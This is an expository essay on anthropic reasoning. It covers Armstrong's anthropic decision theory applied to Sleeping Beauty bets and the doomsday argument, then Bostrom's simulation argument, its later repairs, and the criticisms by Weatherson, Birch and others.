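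The principle of *irrelevant inside details* says that agents should also make the same choice in two problems if the same joint decisions are possible in both and have the same value for each agent. Identical copies can't choose differently, so an outcome where one buys a coupon and the other refuses it doesn't count as possible. A causal decision theorist could object that this assumes the evidential view. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow the principle. He needs it only for agents who are selfish towards their copies.

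### What the coupon is worth

Suppose a machine offers Beauty the tails coupon at a price of £x each time she wakes, and that every pound is worth the same to her. (The seller is a machine so that an altruist need not worry about its losses.)

If Beauty has an impersonal goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, she cares only about how much money goes towards it. On Sunday she can see that she will lose x once on heads and gain 1 − x twice on tails. The expected gain is

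½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive for any price below 2/3, so she commits herself to paying up to 67p. She would do the same if she were a total utilitarian, who wants the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as large as possible, or if she cared equally about all her awakenings and about nobody else.

An average utilitarian wants the highest average wellbeing. If she treats her awakenings as different people and averages over them, two gains of 1 − x count as one, and the expected gain is

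½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

She will therefore pay at most 50p. The two limits match the credences in tails under SIA and SSA, even though both agents used a probability of 1/2 throughout.

The match still holds if the machine offers the coupon only on Monday and tells Beauty what day it is. The total utilitarian now buys once whichever way the coin lands, so her limit falls to 50p. For the average utilitarian, a gain on tails goes to only one of two awakenings and counts for half as much, so her limit falls to 33p. These limits match the probability of tails on Monday, which is 50% under SIA and 33% under SSA. ADT agents can thus act as if they had updated an anthropic probability in the ordinary way, without having one.

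Reference classes also reappear, as groups of people to care about. If an average utilitarian includes Ω other people in her average, the most she will pay on waking is

2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

This is 50p with no outsiders, 57p with one, 64p with eight and just over 66p with 98. These amounts exactly match the probabilities SSA gives the two-person outcome in the incubator when the reference class contains the same number of outsiders. Armstrong compares the effect to a known difficulty with average utilitarianism, where adding unaffected people to the population can change what one should do. The dependence on outsiders is still odd, but Beauty can at least say whom she cares about, whereas it is unclear how she could discover her true reference class.

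Changing what Beauty maximises can also make her plan consistent. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), she follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Each bet multiplies her wealth, and on tails this happens twice. Her bets on Sunday and on waking then agree, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her. She would again pay at most 67p for the tails coupon.

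### Selfish copies

Selfish people are harder to deal with because they may disagree about which outcomes are good. Suppose the incubator can make two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from their names and don't know which of them they are. On tails it makes both. On heads it makes only one, and each is equally likely. If everyone who exists buys a coupon at price x, Sleeping Beauty values the outcomes as follows:

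| World | Non-anthropic probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 67p | 50p | 67p | 50p |

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular body. She doesn't care about a world that contains only Snow White, so her expected gain is ½ − ¾x. This is half the total utilitarian's, so she buys at the same prices. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about whoever has her mind. If only Snow White exists, she values Snow White as herself, but if both exist, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty. Her column matches the average utilitarian's, so she also stops buying at 50p.

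The psychological version has a problem if Sleeping Beauty learns her name. She can then rule out the world that contains only Snow White, which makes tails twice as likely as heads. Even an outsider who learned that Sleeping Beauty exists would pay up to 67p for the coupon. If she follows her original policy, she refuses it at 60p to avoid a loss in a world she knows isn't actual. If she buys it at that price, learning her name has raised her limit from 50p to 67p, and she knew beforehand that learning either name would do so.

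Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept. In the discussion under his later post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, he argues that most versions of it are incoherent. If a machine duplicates you and destroys one of the two, you would normally say that it had transported you, and you would care about whichever survived. It is hard to explain why you should stop caring about either of them when both survive. This may be a good reason to care about all your copies, but it means the theory has no settled advice for people who don't.

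### Self-confirming linkings

Identical copies can be sure they will choose alike. Armstrong extends the method to people who are merely similar by defining a *linking*, which is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if, whenever both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical prisoners, for example, only the belief that they will make the same choice is self-confirming. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they believe they will choose alike, each stays silent, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will make opposite choices, each prefers to be the one who betrays, so both betray and the belief is false.

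An agent using anthropic decision theory (ADT) treats its decision as linked to that of any agent who would do the same. This linking is self-confirming, because the agents' decisions are linked if they all treat them as linked. The agent then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the various worlds.

Suppose two agents with an impersonal goal each have a 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon 5p more because they like its colour. Below 67p both want to buy, and above 72p neither does, so at those prices they can safely believe that they will choose alike. At 70p, an agent who likes the colour would buy if she thought the other would too, but the other may not like it and may refuse. The belief that they will choose alike is no longer self-confirming, so neither buys.

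This example also shows where the theory is incomplete. The agents could adopt a linking that holds only with some probability, and their preference may depend on whether they like the colour. It also matters whether they settle on a linking before or after they find out. They then have to bargain, and Armstrong says that ADT needs a fair or agreed way of dividing the gains, which he doesn't supply. He therefore presents ADT as a practical way to secure certain gains, without claiming it is the ideal decision theory.

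### Updateless and functional decision theory

ADT is the anthropic part of two more general theories. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made any observations, and keeps to it whatever it then observes. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere that procedure runs. For Beauty, the procedure runs once on heads and twice on tails. In *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, Armstrong describes ADT as a piece of updateless decision theory that he can justify with fewer and more natural assumptions.

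Both general theories also cover Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. But taking only the closed box looks like the best policy beforehand.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs alone could lead a causal decision theorist to follow the policy that is best in advance. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box at random or to simulate you and predict that you will choose as the simulation does, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time. On average, every two tosses involve three of you, one of them simulated.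 If you therefore assign probability 1/3 to being the simulation, taking one box has an expected advantage of about $333,000, because a simulation that takes one box causes the predictor to fill it.

The beliefs this requires can be strange. In another example, Dorothea's twin faces the same choice twice, and is likely but not certain to choose as Dorothea does. To get the best policy from causal decision theory, Dorothea can imagine that her twin runs three simulations of her each time and usually follows the majority. She should then give a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. If no one is running simulations, this is hard to accept as a belief about who she is, and seems to be only a device for getting the right decision. Cooper and colleagues also prove that when a small change in an agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in someone else's, there are cases in which no reasonable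 theory of self-locating belief makes causal decision theory agree with the best advance policy. This favours Armstrong's method of choosing the policy directly, though in cases that involve only exact copies, beliefs of the SIA kind do produce that agreement.

### The philosopher and the end of the world

ADT replaces the presumptuous philosopher's confidence in the larger universe with a question about what is at stake in betting on it. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion times as many philosophers, and they all make the same bet. A total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion to one, because a trillion times as many people win if the larger universe is real. Armstrong considers this no stranger than other cases where an enormous benefit outweighs a small probability. A selfish philosopher gains only one prize in either universe, so he bets at even odds.

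Armstrong's selfish philosopher must be psychologically selfish, because a physically selfish one is a trillion times less likely to exist in the smaller universe and so bets like the total utilitarian. Psychological selfishness avoids presumption but has a serious drawback. On the theory of the microwave background mentioned earlier, only one observer in a million measures 2.7 degrees. If the universe is so large that someone with your exact memories gets that result whether this theory or the standard one is true, and you care about just one such person in each case, you should bet at even odds on the two theories despite the measurement. A total utilitarian would bet heavily on the standard theory, because a million times as many people would win the bet if it is true.

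For the doomsday argument, Armstrong compares two coupons that each pay £1. Coupon X pays if some event with probability *p* occurs and ensures humanity's survival, in which case Ω people will live in total. Otherwise only ω people will. Coupon Y pays if an unrelated event occurs, which also has probability *p*. An average utilitarian divides each pound by the number of people who ever live, so the coupons are worth:

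X: p/Ω

Y: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

With *p* = 0.5, Ω = 1,000 and ω = 10, coupon X is worth 0.0005 and coupon Y about 0.025, roughly 50 times as much. The average utilitarian still gives survival a probability of one half, but she prefers Y because it sometimes pays out in a small population, where a pound raises the average by more. Her choice therefore looks like the bet against humanity's survival that the doomsday argument would recommend. A total utilitarian values both coupons at 50p, as does a selfish person who exists whether or not humanity survives.

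Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities suggest. The coupons support the slightly weaker conclusion that people can choose sensibly between such bets without using the doomsday argument. Someone who accepts SSA can agree with every figure and still believe that humanity will probably end early.

### What should Beauty believe?

ADT determines what Beauty should pay for a coupon, but she may also wonder whether she will see heads or tails when someone shows her the coin. The odds she accepts can differ from what she expects to see. She may refuse an even bet on heads because she would lose it twice on tails, and still expect to see heads half the time. Similarly, people who ask whether the universe is infinite often want to know the answer for its own sake.

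Armstrong at first argued that anthropic probability was not a coherent concept. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes a machine that duplicates you at once if a coin landed tails, but only after a minute if it landed heads. Under SIA, you favour tails by 2 to 1 during that minute and then return to even odds, a change you could have predicted from the start. ADT avoids this problem, since a total utilitarian pays more for a tails coupon during the minute only because more copies of her would be buying it if the coin landed tails.

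He changed his mind in January 2019, and argues in *Anthropic probabilities* that the rival rules correctly answer different questions. Suppose there are equal numbers of small universes with one copy of you and large ones with 99, and that every copy observes a long series of random events. The proportion of your copies who live in large universes is 99 per cent, which is the probability SIA gives. The proportion of universes that are large is 50 per cent, which is the probability SSA gives. Among universes that contain someone with exactly your observations, the proportion that are large starts at 50 per cent and rises towards 99 per cent as the copies see different things, as Neal's full non-indexical conditioning implies. On this view, an agent's values determine which question she needs to answer when making a decision.

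People have kept looking for a single answer. Brewer and colleagues suggest imagining a professor who writes a computer program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. But if one person will run the program on heads and two on tails, the professor still has to decide whether it should be right for as many users as possible or in as many worlds as possible. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), which is mainly about probability in quantum mechanics, doubts that self-locating probabilities can be derived in any rationally compelling way. It argues that the structure of the physical world doesn't supply them, and that adding a principle to do so amounts to postulating the answer.

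Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, is more hopeful. Suppose Beauty dreams before the researchers decide whether to wake her, and that her credence in heads is 1/2 while she dreams. Learning that they have woken her today lowers it, because they are less likely to wake her on any given day if the coin landed heads. If she began by treating Monday and Tuesday as equally likely on either outcome, ruling out the combination of heads and Tuesday leaves a credence of 1/3. Ackermans shows that her credence must be below 1/2 using only principles that David Lewis's followers accept, but needs further assumptions about the dreams to reach 1/3. Zhang reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier.

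ADT still depends partly on beliefs, because it needs non-anthropic probabilities to start from. These are easy to find for a coin. For theories of the universe, they are the probabilities that an outside observer would give, but physicists are all inside the universe. Thomas suggested that physicists already take their own place in the world for granted when they call two theories equally plausible. If so, a total utilitarian who multiplies the stakes by the number of her copies counts those copies twice. This is the same mistake made by the Beauty who pays 75p for a coupon.

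## The simulation argument, its derivation and its repair

Anthropic decision theory tells people how to act without settling what they should believe about their own situation. The simulation argument concerns one such belief, which is that we are not living inside a computer. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level of technology survive to become "posthuman", meaning that they acquire most of the technology that physical law allows.
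- Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of a civilisation's earlier history, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If almost everyone like us lives in a simulation, then we almost certainly do too. Bostrom does not argue for the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation. Someone can accept the simulation argument and conclude instead that civilisations like ours nearly always die out, or that the survivors almost never simulate people like us.

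Bostrom's confidence in the hypothesis has never been high. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three propositions. Bostrom (2009), replying to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, said we are probably not simulated. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes to him a figure of about 20 per cent, from a 2005 paper. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number, partly because a number would look more precise than it is. He adds that people often tell him one of the three propositions is obviously true, but they disagree about which one.

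### Minds and computing power

The argument assumes that a mind does not have to run on a biological brain, a view philosophers call substrate-independence. Bostrom needs only a weak form of it, which is that a computer would have experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to the individual synapses. He doesn't assume that any program that behaves like a person is conscious. He takes the weak form as given, though some philosophers reject it.

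He then estimates what an ancestor simulation would cost. Scaling up from the part of the retina that enhances contrast, which engineers had already reproduced on computers, gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Simulating what the senses take in adds almost nothing, and the surroundings need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. Most of the cost is therefore in the brains:

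100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but these factors multiply to about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. The error makes no difference, because the available computing power is so much larger. He cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ operations per second, enough to simulate at least ten thousand brains. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could simulate humanity's entire mental history in 15 millionths of a second, even at the corrected upper figure.

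### The fraction of people who are simulated

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. Let *H* be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. For each civilisation there are then *H* real people and, on average, *pqNH* simulated ones. The *H* cancels, and the simulated fraction is

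f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose only 1 per cent of civilisations become posthuman, only 1 per cent of those are interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. Then *pqN* is 100, and 99 per cent of people are simulated. With the same *N*, simulated people would be in the minority only if *pq* were below one in a million, which would require at least one of the two fractions to be below one in a thousand. A planet-sized computer could make *N* far larger than a million, so *f* is close to one unless *p* or *q* is extremely close to zero.

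A further step is needed to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to what any one of them should believe. Bostrom's "bland" indifference principle says that if a fraction *x* of people with experiences like mine are simulated, and I know nothing that bears on whether I am one of them, my credence that I am simulated should be *x*:

Cr(I am simulated | f = x) = x

Bostrom illustrates the principle with a stretch of junk DNA that x per cent of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Until you have your DNA sequenced, your credence that you carry it should be x per cent, even though the carriers lead different lives from yours. Simulated people likewise don't need to have exactly your experiences, as long as the differences give no clue about who is simulated. Bostrom also points out that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, nearly everyone wins.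 Several philosophers have attacked the principle, mostly over whether we lack such clues.

Because at least one of the propositions must be true, evidence against one supports the others. We would have less reason to think we are simulated if we found that some technology destroys practically every civilisation that develops it, and more reason if we came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight. Bostrom thinks that if we began running ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we almost certainly live in one.

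### The error

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, reported that *H*, the average population, should not have cancelled out of the formula. The formula uses the same average for all civilisations, but ancestor simulations reproduce only the histories of the civilisations that run them. If those civilisations had unusually few people before they became posthuman, their simulations also contain few people, and the formula overstates the fraction of people who are simulated.

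Suppose there are ten civilisations. Nine become posthuman after *H* people have lived in each, and each of the nine runs 1,000 simulations of its own history. The tenth never becomes posthuman, but a million times *H* people live in it before it ends. Here *p* is 0.9, *q* is 1 and *N* is 1,000, so the formula gives 900/901, or 99.9 per cent. But there are only 9,000*H* simulated people, compared with 1,000,009*H* real ones, so the true share of people who are simulated is 0.9 per cent. All three propositions are then false, because most civilisations become posthuman, all of those run simulations, and hardly anyone is simulated.

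### Limiting the population ratio

In one of the two repairs, Bostrom and Kulczycki add the assumption that civilisations which never run many simulations do not have astronomically more people, on average, than those that do. In the example, the tenth civilisation has a million times as many people as each of the other nine, which outweighs the thousand simulations that each of them runs. If each of the nine ran a billion simulations instead, more than 99.9 per cent of people would be simulated despite the tenth civilisation's size.

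They suggest a limit of one million for the ratio and argue that it is generous. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. If civilisations that run simulations typically have about that many people before they start, those that never run them would need an average of more than 100 million billion people to exceed the limit. With a steady population of 20 billion, that would take about 100 million years, which seems ample time for a species to die out or develop the technology.

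Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found a mistake here while trying to formalise the argument in predicate logic. The appendix that is supposed to prove the repaired version limits the ratio to the number of simulations divided by a million, rather than to a million as in the text. If a "significant number" of simulations is 10,000, the civilisations that don't simulate must have, on average, at most a hundredth as many people as those that do, which is a much stronger assumption than the one in the text. The two limits are equal only if a significant number is a trillion.

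Wehr proves that with a true limit of a million, about a trillion simulations is also what the argument needs. The appendix counts 1 per cent as "extremely small" and 99 per cent as "almost certainly". If 1 per cent of civilisations become posthuman and 1 per cent of those run simulations, then one civilisation in 10,000 does so. In the worst case, each of the other 9,999 has a million times as many people. For simulated people to outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, the one civilisation must run

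99 × (9,999 × 1,000,000 + 1) ≈ 990 billion simulations

By Bostrom's estimates this is quite possible. Even on the corrected upper estimate of the computing required, one planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor simulations in less than six months. The problem is that the proposition that almost no posthuman civilisations are interested now means that fewer than 1 per cent of them run a trillion simulations each. A civilisation that ran a billion for historical research would count as uninterested. Bostrom had inferred from the original proposition that posthuman societies must be very unlike ours, with almost no rich individuals who would like to run ancestor simulations and are free to do so. The revised proposition is much less surprising, because it could be true simply because hardly anyone wants to run a trillion.

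The threshold falls quickly if the conclusion is weakened. Wehr offers a version in which all civilisations have about the same population and the conclusion is only that we are more likely than not to be simulated. If 1 per cent of civilisations become posthuman and half of those run simulations, then one civilisation in 200 runs them, and each of these needs to run only slightly more than 200. The repaired argument is valid with either set of numbers, but one has to choose the numbers before judging how plausible each proposition is. Wehr complains that phrases like "significant number" let readers imagine a few hundred simulations when they judge whether posthumans would run them, and a trillion when they judge whether most people would be simulated.

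### Using our place in history

The other repair counts only the people who share some piece of our evidence about where we are in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki use the first computer processor to run at one megahertz, built in the 1970s, as a reference point. The person born closest in time to that event has a "computer age birth rank" of 1, the next closest has a rank of 2, and so on. If your rank is one billion, any history with such a processor and enough births contains exactly one person with that rank, however many people it contains in total.

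If the tenth civilisation in the example also built such a processor before it stalled, the numbers are:

| | All people | People with your computer age birth rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nine simulating civilisations | 9H | 9 |
| Their 9,000 simulations | 9,000H | 9,000 |
| The large civilisation | 1,000,000H | 1 |
| Simulated share | 0.9% | 99.9% |

The last figure, 9,000/9,010, matches the original formula's result. Simulated people are a minority in this universe but a majority at your point in history.

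For this to work, a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations must contain someone with your evidence, and the other histories must not contain vastly more such people on average. You must also have no further information that shows you are probably not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of such information. Suppose every civilisation that ever runs ancestor simulations starts within a year of its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants take more than a few years to do the same. We have had such processors for decades without running ancestor simulations, so we would probably not be simulated.

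Wehr also finds two faults in this repair. One is that the fraction of simulating histories containing someone with your evidence must be substantial compared with the fraction in other histories, not just substantial in itself. This fault seems harmless, because the fraction in other histories cannot exceed one. If half of the simulating histories contain such a person, the fraction in other histories is at most twice as large.

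The other, better objection is that we know more about ourselves than our computer age birth rank. For example, we know that several countries have enough nuclear weapons to wreck civilisation. If civilisations in that position tend to destroy themselves, they rarely get to run simulations, so few simulated people would find themselves in a world like ours. Knowing about the weapons is therefore some evidence that we are real. But in the example, such evidence would have to be about 9,000 times rarer in the simulating histories than in the large civilisation's history to bring the odds down to even. With a trillion simulations instead of a thousand, it would have to be rarer still. Ordinary facts about the dangers we face are unlikely to be such strong evidence, though they also make it more likely that civilisations like ours die out.

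Both repairs assume that the number of people is finite. For an infinite universe, Bostrom again proposes using densities of observers. In the FAQ, he suggests centering a sphere on the computer running our simulation, calculating the fraction of observers within it who are simulated, and finding the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

### Is it the doomsday argument again?

When the paper was still a draft, a reader on a mailing list objected that it was a version of the doomsday argument. Someone who is sure that they are not simulated and that posthumans would run many simulations has to conclude that civilisations like ours die out. Bostrom answered in *Re: The Simulation Argument* (2001) that the two arguments need different reference classes. The simulation argument needs only a class of observer-moments that you cannot tell apart, while the doomsday argument needs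 a class that includes ones you can. In the doomsday argument, you know roughly your birth rank and still compare yourself with people born trillions of places later.

The published paper uses a slightly stronger indifference principle, which also covers simulated people whose lives differ from yours, provided the differences have no bearing on who is simulated. That condition still excludes the far future people of the doomsday argument. The simulation argument is like the dungeon, where the prisoners knew the proportion of blue cells and adding polar bears to the reference class changed nothing. Adding posthumans also changes nothing, as long as the fraction of people like you who are simulated is given. The doomsday argument is like the incubator, where the number of people depends on which hypothesis is true and the choice of reference class matters a great deal.

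Peter Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, also concludes that the two arguments differ enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the doomsday argument to fail. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments* defends the opposite view and offers arguments against the simulation hypothesis that are meant to need no principle of indifference. Bostrom and Kulczycki mention that the doomsday argument could serve as a third repair, though they prefer not to depend on it. If posthumans are left out of the reference class, the doomsday argument implies that histories with vastly more people than have lived so far are rare, and those are the histories that cause the error.

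The simulation argument is harder to separate from the doomsday argument when one asks what follows if we are *not* simulated. Bostrom ends his paper by saying that in that case our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation. Suppose you give each of the three propositions a probability of one third. Suppose also that if the third is true, and almost everyone like us is simulated, there are 1,000 simulated people for each real one, and that otherwise there are none. Your credence that you are simulated is then just under one third. You would certainly be real if either of the first two propositions were true, but would have only a 1/1,001 chance of being real if the third were. Learning that you were real would therefore reduce your credence in the third from one third to about 0.05 per cent. This is an inference from your own position to what people will do in the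 future, as in the doomsday argument.

SIA cancels this shift too, but if each world has the same number of real people, it favours the world full of simulations by about 1,000 to 1 from the start. Learning that you were real would bring that world's probability back to one third. Until you learn that, under SIA you should be 99.7 per cent confident that you are simulated.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues on similar grounds for the simulation hypothesis itself. Given an indifference principle and a suitable reference class, Thomas proves that your odds of being simulated are at least the number of simulated people you would expect per real person if you supposed that you were real. Even a small chance that our descendants will run enormous numbers of simulations makes that expected number high. If you suppose that you are real and still give the world full of simulations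 a probability of one third, you expect about 333 simulated people for each real one, so the odds are at least 333 to 1. Someone who reasons as Bostrom does would lower that probability to 0.05 per cent on supposing that they are real. The expected number is then one half, and the odds of 1 to 2 match the credence of one third that they began with. Whether the simulation argument leaves us undecided or almost certain that we are simulated therefore depends on whether learning that we are real would be such strong evidence about our descendants.

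## Does a world full of simulations mean that I am probably simulated?

Suppose Bostrom's third proposition is true, and almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Bostrom still needs one more step to conclude that we do too, and he uses his indifference principle to make it. Much of the philosophical criticism targets this step. Critics ask whether we know anything that sets us apart from the simulated majority.

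### Four readings of the indifference principle

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, grants Bostrom everything else, and even thinks it likely that simulated people will come to outnumber humans. He treats the indifference principle as one case of a general rule about any property F:

Cr(I am F | a fraction x of people are F) = x

He then considers four ways of reading this rule, and argues that none of them leads to Bostrom's conclusion.

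The rule is false if it covers every property, as Bostrom agrees. Someone who knows that she likes spaghetti westerns shouldn't doubt it just because few people like them.

One could limit the rule to properties that a person doesn't know whether she has. Weatherson's counterexample is a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who knows that over 90 per cent of people are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument in a rocking chair. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Hardly anyone else has ever had it, so almost all simulated people are sumans, and under the rule Rat should be at least 85 per cent confident that she is a suman. But since she has had the experience, she can be a suman only if she is human, and under the same rule she should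 be over 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and therefore not a suman.

The obvious remedy is to exclude contrived properties, such as being a suman, on the ground that Rat knows something relevant to them. Weatherson considers suspending the rule when Rat knows that, if she has the property, she also has some narrower one. She knows that if she is a suman, she is a human suman. But she also knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated "him", so this restriction also stops the rule from applying to being simulated. Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction will do better, because "human" can just as well be defined in terms of "suman" and "him". Nelson Goodman had raised the same problem with "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

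Finally, the rule could govern what Rat should think before she takes her particular evidence into account. Weatherson finds this reasonable, but Bostrom's conclusion then needs the further premise that none of her evidence bears on whether she is simulated. If we have no reason to think that stubbed toes are more common among humans than among simulated people, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to think they are equally common. Pieces of evidence that are individually irrelevant can also be relevant together.

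Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument: reply to Weatherson*, answers that Weatherson has misinterpreted the principle, but accepts that it applies only before one updates on further evidence. The remaining premise is about Rat's evidence, and counting people supports Bostrom's side. Suppose there are 1,000 real people and 9,000 simulated ones, and one in a thousand of each group has had an evening like Rat's. Then one real person and nine simulated people have had such an evening, so the odds that Rat is simulated stay at 9 to 1. Of these ten people, one is a suman and nine are hims, although sumans outnumber hims by about 9 to 1 in the whole population. Rat's evening is therefore strong evidence that she isn't a suman, but no evidence about whether she is simulated.

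This assumes that such evenings are as common inside simulations as outside. Perhaps simulators prefer interesting lives, so a dull life is evidence of being real. Bostrom considers this sort of evidence weak and speculative, and it may not matter much. If there are 100 simulations of our whole history, a janitor's odds of being simulated are already 100 to 1. A million extra simulations of presidents would raise a president's odds to about a million to 1, but that only raises the probability from 99 per cent to almost 100.

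Weatherson puts his objection more directly in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*. Experiences vary so much that perhaps no other being, simulated or not, has exactly the same ones as him. In that case, all the beings with his experiences are material, and he can be certain that he is too. To resist this, Bostrom has to compare Weatherson with people whose experiences differ from his, and say which differences matter.

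### What a real person can see

Externalists about evidence hold that your evidence depends partly on the world around you, not only on how things seem to you. On this view, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if they can't tell the difference. Weatherson suggests that Rat, if she is human, may therefore have evidence that no simulated person has. Someone who identifies evidence with the stimulation of the sense organs, as W. V. O. Quine did, could say the same, because simulated people have no eyes.

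Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have questioned the point about eyes. In a sufficiently detailed simulation, "eyes" refers to whatever its inhabitants see with, so they do have eyes. Thomas notes that this argument works less well for distant things such as galaxies, which simulated people could more easily be wrong about.

In 2011 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Bostrom argued by email about externalism. Bostrom argued that if everyone with our experiences were simulated, we could deduce that we were. By continuity, as the simulated fraction rises through 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent, our credence should presumably rise towards certainty too, rather than stay at zero and jump at the end. Schwitzgebel replied that as long as one person is real, that person may have grounds for believing it that all the others lack. Napoleon had his own reasons for thinking he was Napoleon, so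 he need not have lowered his confidence to 1 in 10,000 even if he had known that 10,000 deluded people thought they were him.

Bostrom then imagined someone who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. If she keeps betting at long odds that she is real, she will soon lose her savings. Externalists can answer that she should bet on being real only on the days when she is. That advice would keep her from going broke if she could follow it, but she cannot tell which days those are. Napoleon had better evidence of who he was, since an army obeyed him, and Schwitzgebel admitted that the two cases differ in important ways.

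In his reply to Weatherson, Bostrom also suggests that if nearly everyone is simulated, illusions are so common that people who know this can't take appearances at face value. This seems right even for externalists. A nurse who knows that nine in ten of the ward's thermometers are stuck at 37 degrees can't learn from a reading of 37 that a patient has no fever, even if hers works. But this depends on her knowing that most of the thermometers are stuck, and we don't know that most people are simulated.

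### Trusting physics but not one's own hands

Birch (2012) argues in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* that Rat has no good reason to doubt that she has real eyes while believing what physicists tell her about computers, as Bostrom's argument requires. Bostrom's case for the three propositions rests on physical evidence that computers could run vast numbers of simulations. The indifference principle, however, applies only if our evidence doesn't favour being real over being simulated, and in that case our evidence can't even show that we have two real human hands. Birch thinks that we know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation. If so, Bostrom has to give up either the evidence about computers or the indifference principle.

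Bostrom and others, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have replied with a conditional argument. If we are simulated, there is nothing left to prove. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound, and at least one of the three propositions follows.

Birch finds this interesting, but denies that it determines how confident we should be that we are simulated. Suppose someone tells you that 60 per cent of people carry a certain gene, and you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Then the figure is right if you aren't a carrier, but the true figure could be anything if you are. Birch sees no reason why you should be at least 60 per cent confident that you carry the gene.

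A reader of the paper pointed out that such a reason follows from the indifference principle itself. Either the figure of 60 per cent is true, or it is false and you are a carrier. If *p* is the probability that it is true, your credence in being a carrier should be

0.6 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is never less than 0.6. Birch agreed that this was valid, but answered that it left out part of the evidence. If the figure is true, then you have also heard the truth, which is more likely to happen to non-carriers. Your credence in that case should therefore be below 60 per cent. Similarly, people with sound evidence about computers are more likely to be real than people in general.

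How much this helps depends on how often simulators mislead people about physics. Suppose there are 100 simulated people for each real one, and only a tenth of the simulated people have sound evidence about computers. Everyone without sound evidence is simulated, and the odds are still 10 to 1 that someone with it is simulated too. Simulators would have to mislead 99 per cent of their people to make the odds even for someone with sound evidence. That seems unlikely for ancestor simulations, since the history they reproduce includes the history of physics.

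But Birch can ask how we know that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. If we might be simulated, our simulators may have given us laws of physics that allow far more computing than the real ones do. Even if running a simulated supercomputer takes a real computer at least as powerful, Birch replies, this doesn't set a lower limit on real computing power, because simulators only have to give one observer the impression that such machines are possible. A simulated person can safely infer only that someone was able to run at least one simulation.

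Birch allows an exception, taken from Adam Elga. If a brain in a vat has exactly my experiences, I can't tell which of us I am, but this doesn't threaten my beliefs about the world we share. If the only difference is that bananas look another colour to the brain, I lose my grounds for believing what colour bananas are, but I can keep my other beliefs. Ancestor simulations would hardly ever duplicate a real person exactly, so a defender of the simulation argument needs a reason to think simulated people get reliable evidence about computing in particular, and Birch finds none.

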